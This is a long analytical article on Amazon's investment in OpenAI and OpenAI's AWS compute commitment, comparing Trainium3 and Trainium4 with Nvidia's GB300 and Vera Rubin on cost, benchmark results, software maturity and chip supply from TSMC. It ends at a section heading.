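Amazon can afford its investment in OpenAI. It had $143 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026, and if the OpenAI shares became worthless, the loss would equal about four months of its operating cash flow. But Amazon also raised $53 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter, and its total long-term debt rose from $66 billion to $119 billion.

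The 10-Q puts Amazon's maximum loss on investments such as OpenAI at roughly their current value plus any money it still has to invest. That maximum covers only the shares, not the chips and data centers Amazon is building for OpenAI, which would also lose value if OpenAI stopped paying and nobody else wanted them.

### The replies

At AWS's 39% margin, OpenAI's $100 billion order would bring in about $39 billion of operating profit, less than the $50 billion Amazon invested in OpenAI. If the margin on AI computing is only 25%, the profit would be $25 billion. A company that gave away $50 billion to win this order would lose money on it. The simplest defense is that OpenAI promised twice as much as it received, so at least half of the money for the order has to come from somewhere other than Amazon. This is true, but it compares Amazon's investment with revenue instead of profit.

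The better reply is that Amazon got shares for its money, at a price set in a funding round that also included SoftBank, Nvidia and more than two dozen other investors. If Amazon had overpaid to win the cloud contract, the others would have overpaid too, and most of them had no chips to sell. Amazon's stake of about 5% would be worth $62 billion at OpenAI's November valuation, or $73 billion if its $50 billion investment is scaled by the rise in OpenAI's valuation since the round. Either way, Amazon has a paper gain of at least $12 billion.

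With a 39% margin on the order, Amazon would come out ahead over the eight years as long as its shares kept at least 22% of the price it paid for them. With a 25% margin, the shares would have to keep at least half. These figures assume that OpenAI pays its AWS bills in full. The critics worry that OpenAI will pay only some of them and that the shares will fall as well.

AWS says other customers would take the capacity if OpenAI didn't pay. There is good evidence of demand in general. AWS's backlog grew by $214 billion between March and September, even after AWS deducted the revenue it earned in those months. Anthropic's new commitment explains at most $110 billion of that growth, and the remaining $104 billion seems to have come mainly from other customers. According to VectorShift's summary of the July earnings call, customers had already reserved most of the capacity planned for 2027.

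The answer is weaker for Trainium, because few companies besides the two labs use the chip at scale. It is weaker still in a slump, when many AI customers might cut back at once. Even then, Amazon would have some protection. Jassy says its servers break even in under three years, on contracts of more than five. If that holds for Trainium, Amazon could lose OpenAI as a customer in the fourth year of a chip's life and still have recovered the chip's cost.

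One term of the contract also suggests that OpenAI cared how well the chips would work. According to the 10-Q, the $100 billion expansion "includes contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips". Amazon hasn't published these obligations, but they probably let OpenAI pay less or take less capacity if Trainium falls short. A customer that only wanted Amazon's money would have had less reason to negotiate such protection, although any customer's lawyers might have asked for it.

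Baker concedes that there is "nothing wrong" with investing in a promising startup that is also a customer. On the public evidence, Amazon's money almost certainly helped OpenAI to place the order, because money is interchangeable and OpenAI was spending far more than it earned. The stronger claim, that OpenAI would not have chosen Trainium without the investment, is plausible but unproven.

### Telling bought demand from real demand

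How OpenAI uses the chips from 2027 will be better evidence of why it ordered them than the size of the order. If it only wanted Amazon's investment, it would probably use as little Trainium as the contract allows, give the chips its least important work, and be slow to adapt new models to them. Using more than the minimum would suggest that it also wanted the chips, especially if it ran ChatGPT on Trainium while it had Nvidia chips to spare.

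A second order would be stronger evidence if Amazon did not invest again at the same time. So would large orders from companies in which Amazon owns no shares. OpenAI has had Amazon's full $50 billion since the summer and might instead try to renegotiate. Neither company has announced a reduction in the commitment, but only four months have passed and none of the committed capacity is in service, so it is too early to draw a conclusion.

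The missing contract terms would also help, especially the two blacked-out conditions under "Commercial Agreements" and any minimum that OpenAI has to pay. These terms may become public soon. Anthropic disclosed its minimum payment to AWS in its IPO prospectus in October, and OpenAI would probably have to disclose any minimum of its own if it goes ahead with a listing.

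## Does Trainium do the work for less?

Trainium3 can probably run AI agents for about half what they cost on GB300, the newest Nvidia system in OpenAI's first AWS contract. In a November 2026 test by SemiAnalysis, Trainium3 processed about twice as many tokens per dollar of ownership cost as GB300. But Nvidia's Vera Rubin processed more per dollar than either, and it will be the main alternative when OpenAI's Trainium capacity arrives in 2027. The test used another company's model, and no comparable results for OpenAI's leading models on Trainium appear to be public.

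### How a Trainium3 chip runs a model

A model consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. To process a token, a chip multiplies grids of weights by the numbers that represent the text, and repeats this for every layer. Trainium3 works on small blocks of these grids, called tiles. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) explains that Amazon designed the whole chip around tiles, while Nvidia's GPUs began as graphics processors and gained their AI hardware piece by piece.

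In simplified form, the chip handles each layer in four steps:

1. Data-movement engines copy a tile of weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into SBUF, a much smaller and faster memory on the chip itself.
2. The tensor engine, which does most of the arithmetic, multiplies the tile by the numbers for the text. It adds the result to a running total in PSUM, a second on-chip memory.
3. Other engines do the work that isn't multiplication of grids, such as softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions.
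4. The chip exchanges results with the other chips that hold parts of the same model.

The tensor engine sits idle while it waits for its next tile of data, so a chip rarely reaches its rated speed. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth even when it moves data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs can't. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a talk by AWS and Anthropic engineers, reports that hand-tuned code kept the tensor engine busy about 90% of the time.

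The fourth step matters because large models don't fit on one chip. A model with 744 billion weights takes up 372 gigabytes at four bits each, and a Trainium3 chip has 144 gigabytes of HBM, so the weights alone need at least three chips. Most large models are also mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks (the experts) and each token passes through only a few. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released on 1 December, sends each token through 8 of 256 experts plus one that all tokens share, according to Xie and colleagues. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips at every such layer.

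In Trainium2 servers, each chip connected directly to only a few neighbors, so data for a distant chip had to pass through others. The main Trainium3 servers have switches that connect every chip to every other. Patel and colleagues say that this design suits mixture-of-experts models better. Each Trainium3 chip can send 1.2 terabytes a second to other chips in the server, twice as much as a Trainium2 chip. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* adds that the switches reduce congestion when many chips exchange data at once.

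### Why reading and writing strain different parts

A model answers a request by first reading the whole prompt (prefill) and then writing the answer one token at a time (decode). *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes prefill as heavy on computing and decode as heavy on memory traffic.

Ergo shows how large the difference is. It has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. At four bits per weight, it would barely fit on four Trainium3 chips. The table gives the shortest possible times on those chips, assuming two calculations per weight and counting only the weights.

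| Task | Time for the arithmetic | Time to read the weights from HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Read a 100,000-token prompt | 1.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Write one token for one user | 0.01 milliseconds | 1.4 milliseconds |

The chips can process a prompt efficiently because they fetch each weight once and use it for thousands of tokens. When they generate a response, they fetch billions of weights for each token, and the tensor engines are idle more than 99% of the time.

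Operators reduce this waste by generating answers for many users at once, so that the chips read each weight once for the whole group. A bigger group produces more tokens per dollar, but each user waits longer for the next token. The gain is also limited because the chips must read a separate record of each conversation, called the key-value cache.

### Trainium3 beside Nvidia's chips

GB300 is Nvidia's system with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and Vera Rubin is its successor. FP4 is a four-bit number format. The Nvidia columns use the company's published ratings.

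| | Trainium3 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic per chip | 2.5 petaflops | 15 petaflops | Up to 50 petaflops |
| Memory per chip | 144 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 4.9 TB per second | 8 TB per second | About 22 TB per second |
| Link speed per chip, one direction | 1.2 TB per second | 0.9 TB per second | 1.8 TB per second |
| Chips in one server | 64 (air-cooled) or 144 (liquid-cooled) | 72 | 72 |

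A single Trainium3 has faster links than GB300, but about 60% of the memory bandwidth and a sixth of the FP4 speed. Amazon's approach therefore works only if the chip is cheap enough to use in larger numbers.

Trainium4 should narrow the gap. Amazon's original target was at least six times Trainium3's FP4 performance, and Dotson reports that the chip has already exceeded its performance goals. 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026) reports that Trainium4 is now expected to have ten times Trainium3's computing power and to launch in the second half of 2027. If that figure refers to one chip's FP4 performance, Trainium4 would reach about 25 petaflops, half of Vera Rubin's rating. Its planned memory bandwidth, four times Trainium3's, would be almost 20 terabytes a second, close to Vera Rubin's. Patel and colleagues expect two versions, one using Nvidia's NVLink connections and the other UALink,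 a rival standard.

Amazon can also speed up decode without waiting for Trainium4. On 1 December it introduced Trainium3SR, a system that pairs Trainium3 with a new chip built around SRAM, a fast memory that accelerators normally have only in small amounts. Trainium3 processes the prompt and the SRAM chip generates the answer, so the system fetches less data from HBM. Dotson reports that Ergo generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system.

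Trainium3SR is in limited preview, and its speed probably adds to its cost, because SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte than HBM. Trainium3SR would suit a programmer waiting for an answer better than an agent working overnight. OpenAI's commitment names Trainium3 and Trainium4, but it is unclear whether it also covers Trainium3SR. OpenAI has already ordered very fast capacity from Cerebras, whose chips also rely on SRAM.

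### The AgentX test

Older tests of inference speed gave a chip a prompt of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens, and measured how fast it produced an answer of 1,000. Agents instead make many requests in a row, each containing most of the text from the one before, and pause to use tools or start smaller agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test in August that replays this pattern, as part of SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX.

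SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes how the test works. SemiAnalysis recorded coding sessions from people who had agreed to share them and selected 393, all of which used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and 44% of the sessions started sub-agents. SemiAnalysis then replaced the original prompts and code with artificial text of the same length, but kept the timing, the repeated text and the branching.

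For each hardware setup, the test warms up the caches and then replays sessions for an hour. It repeats this with different numbers of agents running at once to measure the trade-off between cost and speed. Many operators use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. Guesses about the test's artificial text would succeed at an unrealistic rate, so SemiAnalysis sets the rate from separate measurements.

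Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on 25 November, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*. The results are for GLM-5.2/5.3, a 744-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran in FP4 on vLLM, a free program for serving models to many users. Chen and colleagues label the Trainium3 hardware "PDS", the codename for the air-cooled, 64-chip server.

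SemiAnalysis divides the number of tokens by the total cost of ownership, which covers buying the chip and running it over its life. It assumes the following costs for a large cloud company that owns its chips.

| Chip | Assumed cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| Trainium3 | $1.05 |
| AMD MI355X | $1.50 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $1.86 |
| Nvidia B300 | $2.26 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $2.31 |

Trainium3 beat GB300 at every speed that Faisal lists. Speed here means "P90 interactivity", roughly the rate at which tokens reach the slowest tenth of users. The last column is calculated from the cost table.

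| Tokens per second for each user | Trainium3's work per dollar, relative to GB300 | Trainium3's work per chip, relative to GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 times | 0.90 times |
| About 190 | 2.18 times | 0.99 times |
| About 250 | 2.28 times | 1.04 times |
| About 350 | 2.01 times | 0.91 times |

This explains why EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) could report both a 4% lead and "up to 2.28 times" the performance per dollar. EconoTimes doesn't say what the 4% measures, but work per chip fits exactly. At about 250 tokens a second, a Trainium3 chip does 4% more work in an hour than a GB300 chip. The GB300 hour costs 2.2 times as much, so Trainium3 does about 2.28 times as much work per dollar (1.04 × 2.2). At the other speeds in the table, a Trainium3 chip did slightly less work than a GB300 chip, so its lead per dollar came entirely from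 its lower cost.

The result therefore depends heavily on the cost estimate. If a Trainium3 chip-hour actually costs Amazon $1.50, the best result falls from 2.28 times to 1.6. SemiAnalysis calls the results an "official preview" that may change as it checks them. Members of Amazon's chip team also helped SemiAnalysis staff understand the chip and validate some of their hardware measurements. Amazon therefore had more influence on the comparison than a customer would want, although SemiAnalysis publishes the test's code and data for others to check.

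### How much depends on software

A Trainium3 chip surprisingly kept pace with a GB300 chip, which has more memory bandwidth and much faster FP4 arithmetic. This was partly because Amazon spread the model's experts across many chips, a method called wide expert parallelism that SemiAnalysis credited for the result. Nvidia's system may also have been running well below its potential on this model.

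Trainium3 provides about 4.7 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth for each dollar of hourly cost, and GB300 provides about 3.5. If Nvidia's software improved until both chips used their bandwidth equally well, Trainium3's lead on memory-bound work would shrink from about 2 times to about 1.35 times.

AMD's results on the same model show how much software can change a ranking. With AMD's own serving program, its MI355X was cheaper than Nvidia's GB300 over part of the speed range, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*. With the free program SGLang, Nvidia was up to five times cheaper at 150 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis found in another post with the same title. Trainium's twofold lead could therefore grow or shrink a lot in a few months.

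### The slower first token

Trainium3 takes longer than GB300 to start responding. At the point where Trainium3's cost was most favorable, nine in ten requests received their first token within 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds on GB300, according to EconoTimes. The delay is consistent with the chip's weakness in FP4 arithmetic, because the system must process the whole prompt before it can generate a response.

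For short answers, this delay matters more than writing speed. A 444-token answer takes about 1.8 seconds to write at 250 tokens a second, so a slow request would take about 6.3 seconds in total on Trainium3 and 3.6 on GB300. An agent that made 200 such requests one after another would finish nine minutes later on Trainium3 than on GB300. Most requests are faster than that, and Chen and colleagues found Trainium3 "very competitive" on total time per request, though they too said that the time to the first token needed improvement.

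A nine-minute wait is fine for an agent that checks invoices overnight but might be too long for a programmer watching the screen, so a company selling both services would have a reason to run them on different chips. OpenAI already plans to match chips to jobs in this way.

### The lead that Vera Rubin keeps

Chen and colleagues put Trainium3 ahead of every other accelerator except Vera Rubin at all speeds. InferenceX also covers OpenAI's Jalapeño, but it is unclear whether their comparison included Jalapeño. Faisal reports that Nvidia's own results on the SemiAnalysis site show Vera Rubin processing 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3.

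A Vera Rubin chip costs much more to run than a Trainium3 chip, at $3.61 an hour in SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar*. To do 3.3 times the work per dollar, it must process about 11 times as many tokens. That is possible on paper, since Vera Rubin has 4.5 times Trainium3's memory bandwidth and 20 times its FP4 arithmetic throughput.

Nvidia has published even larger numbers. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin processes up to 30 times as much per megawatt as GB300 on agent work and cuts the cost of a token by a factor of 35. But if Trainium3 does twice as much work per dollar as GB300, and Vera Rubin does 3.3 times as much as Trainium3, then Vera Rubin does only about 7 times as much per dollar as GB300. The factor of 35 probably comes from a particularly favorable speed setting, and GB300's software may also have improved since August.

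Even the smaller figure is a problem for Trainium3, because OpenAI's capacity only begins to arrive in 2027. Most of the improvement will have to come from Trainium4. If Trainium4 processes four times as many tokens as Trainium3, in line with its memory bandwidth, it would match Vera Rubin's tokens per dollar only if a chip-hour cost $1.27 or less. That price is unlikely, because Trainium4 has twice as many memory stacks and uses newer memory. If it processes ten times as many tokens, in line with Amazon's new target for computing power, it could cost up to $3.18 an hour and still match Vera Rubin. The gain for agents should fall between the two, and Nvidia may have a newer chip by the time OpenAI has much Trainium4.

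### What this means for OpenAI's price

SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a Trainium3 chip costs a company like Amazon $1.05 an hour. OpenAI's rent also has to cover Amazon's profit. If the whole $100 billion pays for Trainium3 capacity, the contract implies a rent of roughly $1.25 to $1.82 per chip-hour, which would leave Amazon with 16% to 42% of the rent after its costs. AWS's overall operating margin is about 39%, so the upper half of the range looks more normal, although Amazon may have accepted a lower margin for such a large order.

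OpenAI would be renting either chip, so the relevant comparison is between rents. Microsoft's contract with IREN works out to about $3.24 an hour for a GB300 chip, with the same allowance for power and other equipment as for Trainium. At that rate, a GB300 would cost OpenAI 1.8 to 2.6 times as much per hour as a Trainium3. Since the two chips did similar amounts of work in the AgentX test, OpenAI would get about 1.6 to 2.7 times as much work per dollar from Trainium3. Amazon therefore seems to be passing on most of its cost advantage. But the Microsoft contract dates from 2025 and runs for only five years, and newer rents may be lower.

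The comparison with Vera Rubin is worse for Trainium3. If Nvidia's figures are right, Trainium3 at $1.25 an hour is the better deal for OpenAI only if a Vera Rubin chip rents for more than about $14 an hour, nearly four times its cost of ownership. The actual rent is probably much lower. Trainium3 therefore makes economic sense in 2027 only if Nvidia's figures are too generous or OpenAI can't get as many Vera Rubin chips as it wants. The second is quite likely while computing is scarce.

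### Moving from CUDA to Trainium

Most AI developers write PyTorch code and run it on Nvidia's CUDA. Schultz (2026), in *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer*, puts PyTorch's share at 85% and says moving code to a new kind of chip used to mean rewriting and rechecking it.

Until 2026, PyTorch reached Trainium through an add-on called PyTorch/XLA. PyTorch normally works in "eager mode", which runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so a researcher can stop anywhere and look at the numbers. PyTorch/XLA instead collected operations into a large plan and compiled it before running it. Developers had to add markers to their code to show where each step ended. *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) also notes that the add-on didn't support PyTorch's own tools for dividing work among many chips, and says that researchers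 had to relearn "how to write a training loop".

TorchNeuron, which Amazon scheduled for open-source release on 20 October 2026, replaces this add-on. It supports eager mode, PyTorch's standard compiler and PyTorch's usual tools for spreading work across chips. In the simplest case, a developer moves a program to Trainium by changing the device name from "cuda" to "neuron".

The change covers only what a developer has written in ordinary PyTorch. Leading labs also write their own kernels for the most demanding operations, and a kernel written for CUDA won't run on Trainium. An engineer has to rewrite it in NKI, Amazon's kernel language, and plan how each tile moves between HBM, SBUF and PSUM. Patel and colleagues reported in December 2025 that Anthropic used its own inference program and wrote all its kernels in NKI. OpenAI will probably have to do much the same to get the best performance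 from its 2 gigawatts, so native PyTorch will save it less work than it saves a small company.

### Where testers still had trouble

Chen and Patel tried Trainium3 for a couple of weeks, mainly with TorchTitan, a PyTorch library for training large models. They liked it but ran into "a couple of bugs" and described the software as "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". They said Amazon's profiler, a tool that shows where a program loses time, was far better than Nvidia's or AMD's. Amazon uses up to 80,000 processor cores to test its software automatically, which should help it find faults before customers do.

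Immature software is a bigger problem in training than in inference because researchers keep changing the training code. Each new model structure may need an operation that few people have run on Trainium. When a result looks wrong, the researchers also have to work out whether their idea or the software caused it.

Trainium3's launch settings were another obstacle because they presented the chip's cores to programmers one at a time or in pairs. Patel and colleagues said that expert engineers like this control, but that most researchers want the eight cores to appear as one large unit, and that Amazon didn't plan to offer that setting until mid-2026.

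These problems matter less for the two agent products that OpenAI gave as its reason for the capacity, because both mainly need inference. But along with Trainium3's slow 16-bit arithmetic, they make it less likely that OpenAI will develop a new frontier model on Trainium in the first years of the contract. OpenAI could still use Trainium for part of its training. Labs improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training rewards the good attempts. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, is inference. Chen and Patel report that Anthropic already runs its rollouts on Trainium2 and Trainium3. OpenAI could do the same while it updates the weights on Nvidia chips.

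### What OpenAI runs on Trainium so far

Very little information on this question is public. Neither OpenAI nor Amazon appears to have named an OpenAI frontier model that runs on Trainium, and the committed capacity isn't due until 2027. OpenAI said in its 1 December update that AWS customers can build with Astra and its other frontier models on Bedrock, but AWS chooses Bedrock's hardware, so this doesn't show which chips run the models. According to Amazon, Trainium2 was running most of Bedrock's inference in February, but OpenAI's frontier models were only added in April and could be running entirely on Nvidia GPUs.

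The clearest public evidence comes from Amazon's tests of GPT-OSS, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. Amazon reported three times the throughput per chip and four times faster responses on Trainium3 servers than on Trainium2. The tests prove that an OpenAI design can run on Trainium3, but not that it runs more cheaply there than on Nvidia's chips, because Amazon compared only its own products. Amazon also didn't need OpenAI's engineers for the tests, since anyone can download GPT-OSS.

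### Whether the results carry over to OpenAI's models

OpenAI doesn't publish the size or structure of its frontier models, but they probably have a lot in common with GLM. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model and stores most of its weights in four bits, as GLM did in the test. If OpenAI's larger models are built the same way, they would place similar demands on the chips. Trainium would do worse on a model that needed operations it handles poorly, or one that OpenAI had designed around Nvidia's faster FP4 arithmetic.

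OpenAI won't be using the same software either. The test ran on the open-source program vLLM, while OpenAI's engineers have spent years tuning their own programs for Nvidia's chips. When the first Trainium capacity opens, their Nvidia code will be much more mature than their Trainium code, so Trainium's advantage could be smaller than in the test. That advantage should grow as they gain experience with the chip.

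The type of work may matter most. Quilici and colleagues note that in AgentX sessions, more than 95% of the input is text the system has already processed and cached. For a typical 142,000-token request, a chip has to process only about 7,000 new tokens, so it does relatively little arithmetic. OpenAI's Stateful Runtime Environment is also for agents that work over many steps, so its requests may look similar.

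A law firm's first request about a new 142,000-token contract would need about 20 times as much arithmetic to start. Per dollar of ownership cost, Trainium3 can do about 37% as much FP4 arithmetic as Nvidia's GB300. Nvidia could therefore be cheaper for reading large amounts of new text, if the model can use FP4 throughout. In the eight-bit format FP8, Trainium3 can do about 10% more arithmetic per dollar than GB300.

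## Can Amazon supply the chips on time?

Amazon can probably give OpenAI its first Trainium capacity in 2027 as planned, because TSMC is already mass-producing Trainium3. If Amazon keeps installing chips at its current pace and shares them among its customers, OpenAI would have the full 2 gigawatts around early 2030. If the pace of installation grows strongly, that could happen in late 2028. The tightest limit seems to be how many advanced wafers Amazon can get from TSMC, which also makes chips for Nvidia and Google.

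### Wafers from TSMC

A Trainium3 chip starts as a blank silicon wafer. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer on its 3-nanometer process, which usually takes three to four months, and then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Each Trainium3 has two large compute dies.

OpenAI's order needs a small part of TSMC's output. Amazon hasn't published the size of the dies, but if they are about as large as TSMC's equipment can print, around 65 fit on a wafer. If 70% of them work and each chip uses two, a wafer yields about 22 chips, and 1.1 million chips need around 50,000 wafers. TSMC probably makes more than 100,000 3-nanometer wafers a month, so the order would take about two weeks of that production.

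But other customers want those wafers too. Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's newest TPUs both use the 3-nanometer process. Anthropic is Trainium's largest customer, but its huge order for TPU capacity adds to the competition for wafers. Amazon's own Graviton5 CPU needs them too.

Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip group, told Bloomberg in November that the main challenge for the next Trainium chip will be getting enough supply from TSMC, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Amazon is about to offer Trainium chips to outside buyers.

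Amazon has no quick alternative to TSMC. Nafea Bshara, a co-founder of Annapurna, told a Taiwanese broadcaster in December that TSMC remains the default choice despite its tight capacity. The interview, 三立新聞網's *獨家／「沒魏哲家活不下去」三立財經台專訪AWS副總 揭台積電合作內幕* (2026), also covers TSMC's early investment in Annapurna, which Bshara said no other cloud company could match. That history may help Amazon in negotiations, but Nvidia is a much larger customer. Voltgrid News reports that Amazon is considering a second manufacturer for later Graviton chips. Samsung could start making them in 2028, which would free some TSMC wafers for Trainium, but OpenAI's build-up will have begun by then.

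New factories will also come too late for the first chips. In early December, TSMC committed another $100 billion to chip infrastructure in the United States (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A new factory that took as long would help supply chips for the last years of OpenAI's contract.

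### Packaging and memory

The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the compute dies and four stacks of HBM on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC does much of this work, and Nvidia is its largest packaging customer. Bshara also thanked ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, which suggests Amazon does not depend on TSMC for all of this work.

The 1.1 million chips would need about 4.4 million HBM stacks, or four per chip. A mix of Trainium3 and Trainium4 would need about as many if Trainium4 draws twice the power of Trainium3. Each Trainium4 has eight stacks, but a gigawatt would then run half as many chips.

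Trainium4 may need faster memory than Nvidia uses. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that Trainium4 will have five times Trainium3's memory bandwidth, up from Amazon's original target of four times. That is about 24.5 terabytes a second, or just over 3 from each memory stack. Nvidia's Vera Rubin gets about 2.8 from each of its eight stacks. Memory makers usually produce fewer chips that reach the highest speeds, so Amazon could be competing with Nvidia for the scarcest part of their output.

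Amazon is already paying more for memory. In July it raised its planned 2026 capital spending from $200 billion to $220 billion because of higher prices for memory and other data center components, according to *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Its capital spending in 2025 was $128 billion, D'Innocenzio reports, so higher prices account for more than a fifth of the planned increase from 2025 to 2026.

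The extra $20 billion buys no additional computing, but it suggests that Amazon can still get memory by paying more. That is better for OpenAI than Amazon being unable to get enough memory at any price. If OpenAI's price is fixed, Amazon bears the extra cost, and Trainium4 increases Amazon's exposure to memory prices because each chip has twice as much memory.

### Servers and installation

Manufacturers then mount the chips on boards and build them into racks with CPUs, switches and cooling. One manufacturer, Taiwan's Wiwynn, is spending more than $1.6 billion on a plant in Socorro, Texas, that makes racks for Amazon. Amazon (2026) expects the plant to have over 2,500 workers in 2027 and 4,000 at full capacity, so it will still be growing when OpenAI's first capacity is due. Bshara named Foxconn as another partner.

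Assembly should be easier to expand than chipmaking, because its equipment is less specialized and Amazon can divide the work among several companies. But one missing part can delay a whole rack. Bshara urged Taiwanese suppliers to expand faster and singled out Unimicron, which makes the boards that chips sit on, and Elite Material, which makes the laminate for circuit boards. Shortages may therefore extend to parts much cheaper than the chips.

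The last step is to install the racks in a building with enough power and cooling. The whole process, from starting a wafer to running a server, probably takes six to nine months. TSMC should therefore already be making any chips OpenAI will use in the first half of 2027. Chips from wafers it starts after about June 2027 probably won't be in use until 2028.

### When Trainium4 arrives

Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said on 1 December that Trainium4 servers should "start landing in production in the second half of 2027", Haranas reports. That is more specific than the "2027" the companies gave in February, and less favorable to OpenAI. On 30 November, TechSpot wrote that the chip was due in "the coming months", which may refer to a launch or early samples.

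Large volumes of Trainium4 will probably not arrive until 2028. Trainium2 became generally available in December 2024, and Amazon opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 of the chips for Anthropic about ten months later. At a similar pace, Trainium4 would reach that scale in mid to late 2028. OpenAI's 2027 capacity will therefore be almost entirely Trainium3.

There is no public sign of a design problem, and Garman said the chip was performing better than Amazon had projected. But DeSantis's concern was about supply, and a chip that does well in the laboratory can still fall behind schedule in volume production.

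A delay to Trainium4 would hurt OpenAI more than one might expect from its length, because AWS began offering Nvidia's Vera Rubin on the day Garman spoke, at least seven months before the first Trainium4 servers will arrive. If Trainium4 is late, OpenAI may have to fill more of its 2 gigawatts with Trainium3, which, by Nvidia's figures, does much less work per dollar than Vera Rubin.

### One chip every 14 seconds

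Jassy said in October 2026 that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That is about 2.25 million chips a year, so at that rate Amazon could install 1.1 million in about six months.

But the rate includes Nvidia's chips. AWS plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs, or about 1 million a year, which leaves 1.25 million Trainium chips a year, 56% of the total. This fits Amazon's earlier statement that Trainium made up over half of the AI chips it received in the year to April.

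OpenAI also has to share the Trainium chips with other customers. If Amazon divided them between OpenAI and Anthropic in proportion to their contracts, with Anthropic taking its maximum of 5 gigawatts, OpenAI would get two sevenths, or about 360,000 chips a year. The table shows how long Amazon would take to fill OpenAI's order at a constant rate, using low, middle and high estimates of the number of Trainium3 chips in 2 gigawatts.

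| Chips that go to OpenAI | Chips per year | 0.8 million chips | 1.1 million chips | 1.9 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI chip Amazon installs | 2.25 million | 0.4 years | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |
| Every Trainium chip | 1.25 million | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Half of the Trainium chips | 625,000 | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 3.0 years |
| Two sevenths of the Trainium chips | 360,000 | 2.2 years | 3.1 years | 5.3 years |

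The last row is probably the most realistic. Anthropic may take less than its maximum, which would leave more for OpenAI, but Bedrock, smaller customers and Trainium3SR systems also need chips. Dotson reports that Amazon will add more Trainium3SR systems over the next few months. If deliveries to OpenAI began in January 2027, OpenAI would have the full 2 gigawatts in early 2030 under the middle estimate.

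Trainium4 could shorten the schedule. If half of the capacity used Trainium4 and each of those chips drew twice the power, OpenAI would need a quarter fewer chips, about 825,000 on the middle estimate. Amazon could then finish by mid-2029 at the same pace.

Growth in chip installations could help more. If Amazon installs 40% more Trainium chips each year, in line with Jassy's forecast for AWS's sales, OpenAI's two-sevenths share would be 500,000 chips in 2027 and 700,000 in 2028. The total would reach 1.1 million around November 2028. Some growth is likely, because Amazon expects its capital spending to rise "significantly" in 2027.

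Recent growth in the number of chips has been much slower than 40%, however. Amazon received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year to April and was installing them at a rate of 2.25 million a year in October, which is at most about 7% higher. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because one counts deliveries and the other installations, and newer chips do more work. But they give little reason to assume that Amazon can quickly install far more chips.

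### The queue for AWS capacity

Customers have booked all of AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of it for 2027, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026). Jassy said in July that AWS would be unable to meet all demand in either year, and called existing demand for 2028 "striking". He didn't say how much 2028 capacity customers had reserved.

Amazon's full order book isn't bad for OpenAI in itself, because it presumably includes the capacity OpenAI signed for in February. But Amazon has hardly any idle chips, so it can't easily make up the difference if a shipment for OpenAI arrives three months late. OpenAI would also struggle to get more Trainium than it ordered if its agents became popular sooner than expected.

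In early 2026, two large customers asked to buy all of Amazon's Graviton capacity for the year, and Amazon refused because other customers needed it. The same policy for Trainium would keep Anthropic from taking the capacity OpenAI needs, but it would also stop OpenAI from getting chips ahead of smaller customers.

### Whether outside sales would take OpenAI's chips

Amazon's outside sales of Trainium are due to start in late 2027, just as it begins installing Trainium4 and building up OpenAI's capacity. Those sales will draw on the same supply.

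TechSpot cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3 chip. At those prices, even a modest $5 billion of sales would use 200,000 to 250,000 chips. That is 16% to 20% of the Trainium chips Amazon now installs in a year, and more than half of OpenAI's likely annual share.

Amazon has good reason to supply OpenAI before it sells chips to outside buyers. It promised OpenAI the capacity by contract more than a year before the first outside sale, and it would gain little by upsetting a customer worth $100 billion to win a much smaller one. While chips are scarce, it also earns more by renting them out than by selling them.

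Amazon may have decided to sell chips to outside customers because its supply has improved. The headline of Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, links TSMC's capacity to that decision. If Amazon has secured more wafers, it could sell some chips without reducing OpenAI's supply. DeSantis's remark a month later suggests that a comfortable surplus is unlikely, at least for Trainium4. The risk to OpenAI is probably small in 2027, when outside sales will only be starting, and larger from 2028 if Amazon signs outside contracts with firm delivery dates.

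### How much delay the contract allows
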